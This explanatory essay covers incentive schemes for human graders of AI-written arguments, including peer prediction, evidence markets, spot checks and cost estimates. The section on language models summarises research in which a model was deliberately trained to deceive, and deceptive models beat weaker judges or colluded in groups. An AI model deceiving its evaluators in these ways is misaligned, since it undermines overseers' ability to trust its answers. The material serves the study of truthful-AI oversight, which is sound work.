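Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared many ways of scoring one text against another on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They tested whether each method agreed with human ratings, whether it penalised texts that had lost information, and whether simple tricks could raise its scores. The tricks included rephrasing a text, adding empty sentences, and making every claim more positive, more negative, vaguer or more extreme.

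A language model acting as judge matched human ratings most closely, but the tricks could raise its scores. Methods based on mutual information, including Lu and colleagues' rule, resisted the tricks better. A new method that measures shared information statement by statement was the most robust overall. This partly reverses the earlier result on conference reviews, where predicting tokens worked better than predicting judgments.

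Some of these methods also compare each review with one written about an unrelated item and subtract whatever the two have in common from the score. This applies the multi-task penalty for chance agreement to text and removes the reward for phrases that appear in every review.

In these tests, a method counts as resisting a trick if the researchers find no significant rise in its scores. A noisy method can pass this test more easily. The theory also covers only changes that add no information about the item. If most readers of an argument raise the same bad objection, that objection carries information about the argument and about what the next reader will write, so a score based on mutual information rewards it.

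### When language models give the answers

The same rule can score answers written by AI systems. Qiu, Carroll and Allen do this in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, for cases where no reliable person or model can judge the answers. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, which can be much weaker, acts as the scorer, which the paper calls an "expert":

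1. The scorer sees a few earlier questions with the answers of two participants, called Alice and Bob.
2. It then sees a new question and Alice's answer, and the researchers record the log probability it gives to Bob's actual answer.
3. They repeat this without Alice's answers.
4. Alice's score for the round is the difference. Every participant takes each role in turn, with every scorer.

An accurate answer tends to earn more because it helps predict what other participants will write, including their likely mistakes. The scorers can also earn points for accurate forecasts, though the experiments didn't use this. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) likewise rewards both sides, the agents for preserving information in their reports and the overseer for accurately estimating how much information the reports share.

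The first of Qiu and colleagues' two theorems assumes that all participants and scorers share a prior about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answers and forecasts are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. But the proof allows a participant only to alter her own private answer before reporting it, so it doesn't cover participants who coordinate by basing their reports on something else they can all see, such as the wording of the question.

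The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that participants and scorers draw their priors independently from one population, and that two quantities have upper limits. The first, *I*₀, is the most that one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's. The second, *L*₀, is the most that two priors can differ in the log probability they give to an answer. If lying is to gain no more than *ε*, with probability 1 − *δ*, the number of participants and the number of scorers must each be at least

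(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀) / *ε*) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀) / *ε* + |*A*| / *δ*),

where |*A*| is the number of possible answers.

The formula requires about 1,300 participants and 1,300 scorers for a choice between two answers, and about 1.6 million of each for free text of up to 1,023 characters. These figures assume that *ε* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.05, and the two limits add up to 2, which is about right for a panel that includes the convinced atheist. The experiments mostly used a handful of participants and a single scorer, so their results are empirical and not backed by this guarantee.

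### Training a model to be truthful again

The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 fields, from mathematics to law. Every question had a known answer, but the researchers used the answers only to check the results, not for scoring or training.

In the training experiment, the researchers first taught a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to deceive, using 50,000 false but convincing answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to favour answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. The model regained most of the lost accuracy, although the model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge model's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

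The answers in these pairs came from four copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, only one of which had instructions to deceive. Each honest answer could therefore be used to predict two other honest answers.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model and measured how well the scores distinguished between them. The scores worked better when the participants were much larger than the scorer, including when they were over 100 times its size. A model acting as judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

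The researchers compare the scorer to a juror and Alice to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage.

The trend isn't smooth. A 360-million-parameter scorer rated the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored versions of itself, it did so on 53%, and in one pairing the figure was 44%. The method also seems better at catching deception than mistakes. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter scorer and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, while a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24.

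For a company that grades philosophy, the differences between fields matter more. Average scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and physics (0.75), but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). The researchers suspect that disagreement between priors causes similar differences in how well the method resists deception. They recommend testing a scorer before using it, which a company can do in mathematics. To do the same in philosophy, it would need arguments whose flaws experts already agree on.

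### When most of the models deceive

The theorems assume that only one participant deceives. An appendix gives results for groups of four in which several participants were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better.

A scorer with 360 million parameters did better. Honest participants still scored higher than deceptive ones when two of the four participants were deceptive, though the results were mixed when three were. On average, a single participant would not gain by switching from honesty to deception while the others stayed as they were, even in a mostly deceptive group.

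This is only a mild test of collusion, because the participants were told to mislead, not to coordinate their answers or raise their scores. The result for the larger scorer still suggests that shared error could be a problem, since the rule scores a false answer the same way whether three models give it on purpose or all believe it.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies multi-task peer prediction to language models, using Kong's determinant measure. It treats the models' reports as independent given the truth because each model runs separately. This is a weak reason, because models that learned from the same material can make the same mistakes even when run separately. Zhang and colleagues found that separate runs of one model stayed related even after adjusting for another run. A panel of similar models could therefore all be wrong about a persuasive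 argument.

### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays its traders once the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed a *self-resolving* market for questions whose outcome never becomes known, which Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence Markets*. People arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organiser then treats the last forecast as if it were the truth, and pays the earlier participants for how well they predicted it. If the last forecast is *r*, someone who stated *p* gets

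*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*).

This score is highest on average when *p* equals the value she expects *r* to have. Suppose the first grader sees a flaw, believes there is a 0.6 chance that the argument is flawed, and reports that probability. If the second grader also sees a flaw, which happens 40% of the time, he raises the forecast to 0.9. Otherwise he lowers it to 0.4. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, so her honest belief is also her best prediction of *r*. She did better by stating 0.40 under reciprocal scoring because the other group couldn't see her report, whereas here later graders start from it.

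The design depends on later participants giving earlier forecasts their proper weight. Suppose the first grader finds a subtle equivocation and is certain that the argument fails. If she states 0.99, later graders who read the argument and find nothing wrong will lower the forecast, so she does better by stating a lower number herself. For a philosophical claim, the market would need later readers to be at least as likely as earlier ones to recognise the decisive consideration, but they see only her number, which doesn't show them where to look.

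In a companion proposal, Srinivasan and colleagues ask people for their reasons instead of their forecasts. If three graders each say 0.9, they may have found three separate flaws or the same one, and a reader can tell which only from their reasons.

### Trading reasons alongside beliefs

Hossain and colleagues combine the two ideas in an *evidence market*, where a trader can bet on an answer, submit evidence, or do both, and everyone can see the evidence so far. The market pays more for evidence when its forecast is less certain. If no outside event will settle the question, the organiser waits for a set number of pieces of evidence and then draws the result at random, giving an answer a higher chance if a larger share of the evidence supports it.

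The random draw limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence against her own bet. Suppose the market closes after 100 pieces, and 60 of them support "flawed" and 40 support "sound". A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is:

| Temperature | Chance of "flawed" with 60 pieces in favour | With 61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 90% |
| 1 | 55% | 55.5% |

At the higher temperature, one piece of evidence hardly matters, but the result is close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues prove that stating honest beliefs and submitting all one's evidence is always within a small margin of the best strategy. Their model assumes that traders already have their evidence, so it doesn't account for the effort of finding it, which is most of a grader's work.

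The main example is deciding which of two AI models is better at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, which a model gets either right or wrong. Counting the evidence makes sense here because a model that answers more questions correctly is better. It makes much less sense for a philosophical argument, where one good counterexample can outweigh 60 remarks in the argument's favour. Traders could also split one objection into five to make it count five times, unless the organiser filters out repeats.

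Someone must also decide whether each piece of evidence is good. Hossain and colleagues consider peer prediction for this, but reject it because the same people could be both traders and reviewers. Instead, they use a language model as the default reviewer and let anyone who disagrees stake money on a challenge. This assumes that checking reasoning is easier than producing it. That holds for a test question with a clear answer, but a language model can accept a bad critique, as Claude Opus 4 did with the Aunt Dahlia argument. A trader could profit from such a critique until somebody noticed the mistake and was willing to bet that the next reviewer would notice it too.

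## How would a pay scheme for graders of AI-written arguments work?

No published trial seems to have used peer prediction or the truth serum to pay people who grade AI-written arguments. The nearest use with human participants is in *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), an experiment on what people consider a fair risk score from an algorithm. On the most subjective questions, the top 10% of participants by a simplified truth serum score received a $5 "honesty bonus". On questions that asked for a number, the 10% who wrote the most detailed and persuasive rationales received $5. The second bonus rewards persuasiveness, so it would be a bad model for a company worried about persuasive mistakes.

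Other recent work applies the rules to AI models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train models not to tell users what they want to hear. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scoring two models on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor. Paying people $25 per argument to read that many arguments once would cost more than $900,000, which may be one reason nobody has published a trial with human graders.

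### Six steps

A company could build a scheme by combining parts that researchers have studied separately. Suppose it wants five verdicts on each of 1,000 arguments. It gives each grader batches of 20, each with 18 real arguments and two disguised spot checks.

1. The grader reads each argument alone. She sees no verdict from a colleague or an AI system, because either would give everybody the same thing to copy.
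2. She answers one narrow question, such as whether any step fails to follow from the earlier ones. Even an atheist and a believer can start with similar expectations about that.
3. If she finds a flaw, she marks the sentence and explains the problem in a line or two. A match on the sentence is much stronger evidence than two matching ticks.
4. She predicts how many of the other four graders will report a flaw. This lets the company notice when objections are more common than the panel expected. It pays a little for accurate predictions but keeps them out of the pay for verdicts, because philosophers predict each other poorly.
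5. Once all the reports are in, the company picks a random peer for each argument and works out the penalty for chance agreement from arguments for the same conclusion. Graders can't arrange matches with a partner they don't know, and following a party line earns nothing.
6. Only then do graders discuss the arguments. The company keeps both the original and the revised reports, but bases pay on the originals, so nobody can earn more by talking a colleague into agreement.

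The first step matters even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had already filled in. They had a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work, and those who liked AI more left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference. If graders see a chatbot's verdict first, the company can't count on pay to undo the effect.

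Discussion is worth having but takes a lot of time. The meetings for *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* had four to six people present and took 40 to 60 minutes of working time per critique. The company would probably hold discussions only for arguments on which the reports conflict.

### What the stakes would be

The earlier examples assumed that reading an argument takes $2 worth of effort, which is too little for most philosophy. Suppose a careful reading takes half an hour and the grader's time is worth $50 an hour, so each reading costs her $25.

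Under the multi-task rule, a careful grader averages 0.08 points per argument when her peers are careful, and one who doesn't read averages zero. The company must therefore pay $25 / 0.08, or about $312 per point. It can score spot checks the same way, using the right answer instead of a peer's verdict. A careful grader gives the right answer 84% of the time and would match it by chance 68% of the time, so she averages 0.16 points per spot check, and the required payment falls to about $156 per point.

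| | Peer score | Spot check |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for careful reading | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Stake per point that covers $25 | $312.50 | $156.25 |
| Pay if both answers are "flawed" | +$250 | +$125 |
| Pay if both answers are "sound" | +$62.50 | +$31.25 |
| Pay if only the grader says "flawed" | −$62.50 | −$31.25 |
| Pay if only the grader says "sound" | −$250 | −$125 |

Either way, the careful grader averages $25 per argument. These spot-check figures assume the company checks every argument. If it checks one in ten and pays nothing for the rest, the stake on a checked argument rises to $1,562.50 per point, and a grader who misses a flaw in that argument owes $1,250. Careful graders miss 40% of flaws, so few people would accept these terms.

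The company can avoid negative payments by paying prizes for correct answers and nothing for wrong ones. With spot checks, prizes of $250 for "flawed" and $62.50 for "sound" make reading the argument worth $25 more than always giving the same answer. A careful grader then averages $75 per argument. With peer scores, the prizes have to be $500 and $125, and a careful grader averages $125. Avoiding negative payments therefore triples the cost with spot checks and multiplies it by five with peer scores.

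### Graders who have a chatbot

These stakes make careful reading worthwhile compared with not reading. A grader who has a chatbot has a better alternative. Suppose the chatbot spots 30% of flaws and calls 17.5% of sound arguments flawed. It says "flawed" 20% of the time, just as careful graders do, so the totals look normal. The table shows what she can expect if all her colleagues submit the same chatbot's verdicts:

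| | Spot check | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Copies the chatbot | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The peer score rewards copying because copiers always match each other, while a careful reader matches them only slightly more often than chance.

Suppose the company pays for a weighted average of the two scores, with weight *w* on the spot check. Careful reading earns more than copying if

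0.16*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*) > 0.04*w* + 0.32(1 − *w*).

This requires *w* to be more than 0.30 / 0.42, or just over 71%, even if reading costs the grader nothing. If reading costs the grader $25, the company would have to pay $694 per point if *w* is 80%, $321 if it is 90%, and $208 with spot checks alone. While everyone else is copying, any weight on peer scores raises the amount the company must pay to encourage careful reading.

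The company could reach a weight of 71% by checking only one argument in ten, as long as it pays at least 22.5 times as much per point for a checked argument as for an unchecked one. But with such large payments riding on a few arguments, graders could again end up owing money.

Peer scores are more useful when most graders are careful. If all her colleagues read carefully, a grader averages 0.08 by doing the same and 0.02 by copying. But once more than a sixth of them copy, she does better by copying too, even if reading takes her no effort.

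Gao and colleagues describe a way to keep peers honest that de Alfaro and colleagues proposed in 2015. The organiser arranges graders in layers, scores the top layer against trusted answers, and scores each lower layer against the one above it. If the top graders have enough reason to read, so does each layer below, which leaves honesty as the only equilibrium. On the panel, the company would have to pay the lower layers about $417 per point to make reading better than copying. Each grader also has to know which layer she is in and trust that the graders above her are careful.

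### Which numbers matter most

All of these inputs are invented, and some matter much more than others. The next table changes them one at a time. The first column of figures leaves out the cost of reading. The second assumes that the company checks every argument and pays only for spot checks.

| Assumption | Weight that spot checks need | Stake per point for reading to beat copying |
|---|---|---|
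| Original figures | 71% | $208 |
| The chatbot is useless | 67% | $156 |
| The chatbot catches 50% of flaws, with 12.5% false alarms | 87% | $625 |
| Careful graders catch 80% of flaws, with 5% false alarms | 59% | $125 |
| Copiers match each other on 88% of arguments, not all | 60% | $208 |

The chatbot's accuracy has the largest effect because the company is paying for the difference between a careful grader and one who copies the chatbot. If the chatbot does as well as a careful grader on the checked arguments, no stake is large enough to make careful grading worthwhile for the grader. Gao and colleagues note that an organiser wouldn't want to pay for effort if a free signal were perfect. But if the chatbot catches the planted flaws and misses the real ones, the company still needs careful graders, and the scheme gives them no reason not to copy.

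How often copiers agree with each other also matters a lot. If they agreed on fewer than 70% of arguments, a lone careful reader would outscore them even on peer scores alone. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found that different language models caught surprisingly different errors, so graders who use different chatbots may agree less than this example assumes. The company can't rely on that disagreement if most of its graders use the same chatbot.

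Peer scores depend more on the graders' own accuracy than spot checks do. If graders caught only 40% of flaws, the stake needed to cover reading would rise from $156 to $260 with spot checks, but from $312 to $868 with peer scores.

The company controls one input, the share of spot checks that contain a flaw. Raising that share to half increases the margin for careful reading from 0.16 to 0.25. Because only two arguments in each batch of 20 are spot checks, the overall share of flawed arguments rises from 20% to about 23%, which graders are unlikely to notice.

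### How much checking can peer scores replace?

Gao and colleagues proved that paying a flat amount for unchecked answers requires fewer spot checks than paying by peer score. In *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), Xu, Zhang and colleagues dispute how far this result applies. The result holds the payment for each checked answer fixed, although an organiser could check fewer answers and pay more for each. It also adds up payments task by task, whereas a tournament that ranks workers often motivates them at lower cost. It assumes, too, that people who make no effort all see exactly the same low-effort signal.

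Xu and colleagues ask what share of tasks an organiser would have to check to motivate effort as well as a given peer-prediction rule does. They simulated 50 workers who each answered 50 of 500 tasks, using error rates from a real labelling job. When workers made 60% of full effort, correlated agreement was as effective as checking slightly under half the tasks. Simple agreement and the Peer Truth Serum were as effective as checking more than 60%. When everyone made little effort, peer scores were far less effective because they relied on answers that were mostly noise.

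These figures are probably too optimistic for the grading company. The simulated tasks had four possible answers, all fairly common, and workers at full effort were right 67% to 87% of the time. Workers who made no effort guessed independently rather than relying on the same chatbot.

A similar measure for the panel is how much reading raises a grader's average score relative to the random variation in that score. By this measure, if everyone reads carefully, the multi-task rule does as well as randomly checking 25% of arguments. If half of a grader's peers write "sound" on everything, it does only as well as checking 11%. Peer scores can therefore replace some checks when graders read carefully, but they are less useful when many graders don't, which is when the company needs them more.

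### Making spot checks

Philosophy has few arguments with known answers, so the company would have to make its own. It could do this by inserting a flaw into an argument that experts accept. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, similarly paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

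Asking graders for an explanation would show the company whether they found the planted flaw or merely said "flawed". Discarding planted flaws that a chatbot catches would lower the score of a grader who copies the chatbot. If the chatbot flagged the remaining planted flaws no more often than it flags sound arguments, the stake needed to make careful reading pay better than copying would fall from $208 to $156. But people may also miss the remaining flaws, which would raise the stake again.

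Planting good flaws takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes a set of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. AI models caught nearly all the errors in the first version, and deleting text as well as altering it produced better ones. In *FLAWS* (2025), AI models generated errors for 623 scientific papers, and the researchers filtered out errors that were invalid or too easy. About 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors passed this filter, compared with only 7% of GPT-5's.

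The wording of a planted flaw can also reveal it. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes an early test in which a program added a sentence that named the flaw, and a detector that searched for the same words found every flaw. The researchers then planted flaws by removing supporting evidence or rewriting whole sections, and avoided the words the detector looked for.

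Deleting a premise creates a subtle flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and AI models had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or invented facts. But philosophers often leave obvious premises unstated, and a good grader may reasonably supply the deleted one herself. The company should delete only premises that the argument needs and that a reader wouldn't take for granted.

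The scheme also needs arguments that are known to be sound. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on three copies of each paper with added errors and one clean copy, which made it possible to count false alarms too. A clean copy of a philosophical argument may still contain a real flaw that the experts missed, so if a grader objects to one, somebody should read her explanation before docking her pay.

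Formal logic can settle some cases. Once someone has translated an argument into symbols, a computer can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The hard part is translating it correctly. An old joke goes that nothing is better than eternal happiness, a ham sandwich is better than nothing, and so a ham sandwich is better than eternal happiness. If the translator uses one symbol for both uses of "nothing", the argument passes the check. Formal checks therefore work best on steps that are already precisely worded, and they can miss the many persuasive flaws that depend on imprecise wording.

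### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Evidence conflicts on whether planted errors are harder to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than bugs that contractors had found in ordinary work. That comparison is biased, since someone had already caught all the natural bugs. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports the opposite for automated checks on answers from databases. Some checks stopped every planted error of the kind they covered, and others stopped 70% to 90%, but the system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI model produced by itself.

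If the planted flaws are too easy to find, graders will learn to look only for those. Suppose skimming takes $5 worth of effort and catches 55% of planted flaws, while careful reading catches 60%, and both produce the same rate of false alarms. Even if the company checked every argument, it would have to pay $1,250 per point to make the extra $20 of effort worthwhile. If skimming catches only 30% of natural flaws, the spot checks will make the panel look much better than it is.

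In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) give two requirements for spot-check questions, which they call golden questions. The correct answers should be certain, and the questions should look like the rest of the work. The researchers tested the second requirement with 90 people who compared AI-written answers. Some golden questions looked ordinary, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the ordinary-looking questions were a better sign of poor work elsewhere than mistakes on the others.

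Liu and colleagues find questions whose answers are certain by choosing those on which an AI model is most confident. This could backfire for the grading company, because a chatbot would probably get the same questions right. The company needs flaws that experts agree on but chatbots often miss, and nobody knows how common those are in philosophy. It can at least compare how often each grader finds planted flaws with how often she finds natural ones that a later discussion confirms. If the two rates differ widely, the company should change the planted flaws.

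### Simpler ways to pay

A flat $25 for each reading would cost $125,000 for 1,000 arguments with five readings each. Flat pay gives graders no reason to read carefully, but some will anyway, the way many people in the box experiment counted zeros for a flat fee. The company could begin with flat pay and hidden spot checks that don't affect earnings. If graders already catch planted flaws about as often as trusted experts do, a complicated payment rule would add little.

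Spot checks alone are the next simplest option. With prizes that nobody has to repay, making careful reading more worthwhile for graders than copying the chatbot would cost about $100 per reading on average, or $500,000 in all. Peer-score prizes would cost $167 per reading, even if everyone else were careful.

A bonus for passing a test is cheaper but easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues show that graders will reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. A careful grader on the panel averages 0.16 on spot checks, so if the company pays a bonus to everyone above 0.12 and checks a great many answers, she can skip nearly a quarter of the reading and still be fairly sure of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues warn that a cutoff can remove the incentive to be honest under peer-prediction rules.

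The company could instead use spot checks to decide whom to keep. Suppose it plants one flaw in each batch and, after ten batches, drops anyone who caught fewer than four. This rule would drop about 5% of careful graders and 65% of those who copy the chatbot. The company would also have to check for false alarms, or graders could pass by marking everything "flawed". A copier saves $5,000 worth of reading over those 200 arguments, so she does better by working honestly if keeping the job is worth at least $8,400 to her. If the company paid $40 per argument instead of $25, the extra $15 would add up to $8,400 over about 560 future arguments. The 5,000 readings would then cost $200,000, less than half as much as the prizes, but the scheme works only for people who want to stay.

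Alternatively, a few trusted experts with reputations to protect can grade arguments without a payment formula. For the conceptual reasoning dataset, Cooper rated most of the critiques, and three colleagues each rated more than 100 of the same ones as a check. The dataset keeps their explanations and their ratings from before and after discussion, so anybody with access can see why a rater changed her mind. But reputation gives an expert a reason to be careful only if somebody competent will later read her explanations, and it may discourage her from defending an unpopular verdict. A small group of colleagues can also share blind spots.

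For a first attempt, the best value looks to be paying graders a flat rate, testing them with hidden checks, and giving steady work to those who pass. The company could save its experts for writing the checks and settling disputes.

### Where peer scores add most

Peer scores can still be useful if nobody's pay depends on them. They take almost no computation, and they use the 18 real arguments in each batch, which spot checks don't cover.

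The company could use peer scores to find careless graders. Over ten batches, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of careful graders would catch about 66% of graders who copy a chatbot when nobody else on the panel does. Ten planted flaws would catch roughly the same share, and the company could catch more by using both methods. But once more than a sixth of the panel copies the same chatbot, the copiers score higher on average than the careful graders. Adjusting the scores for chatbot verdicts that the company collects itself helps somewhat, but when Zhang and colleagues tested this, some real workers still scored below the average simulated cheat. They also conclude that catching subtler cheating may require many checks against known answers.

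The best grader on the panel may get a low score, so someone should read a low-scoring grader's explanations before deciding whether to dismiss that grader.

The other use is to decide which arguments need a second reading. The table shows what three rules would do with 1,000 arguments from the original panel. It assumes that each argument has five careful graders and 20 sentences that could contain a flaw.

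| Send for a second reading if | Flawed arguments sent (of 200) | Sound arguments sent (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone reports a flaw | 198 | 328 |
| Two or more report a flaw | 183 | 65 |
| Two or more mark the same sentence | 183 | 4 |

If flaws are reasonably easy to see, requiring graders to object to the same sentence catches nearly the same flawed arguments as acting on a single objection, with far fewer false alarms. For a persuasive flaw that only one grader in ten catches, the company should act on a single objection, because at least one of the five graders will report the flaw 41% of the time, but a majority will do so less than 1% of the time.

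The company can show each objection to the graders who didn't raise it and ask whether it succeeds. The grader who wrote it shouldn't vote on it, since McAleese and colleagues found that contractors tended to overrate their own critiques. Suppose the other graders recognise 80% of successful objections and wrongly accept 20% of bad ones, as in the earlier example about critiques. If an objection needs three votes out of four to be accepted, the panel would catch about a third of the persuasive flaws and wrongly reject about 1% of the sound arguments. At $5 per judgment, the second round would add at most about $12,000 to the $125,000 for the first readings.
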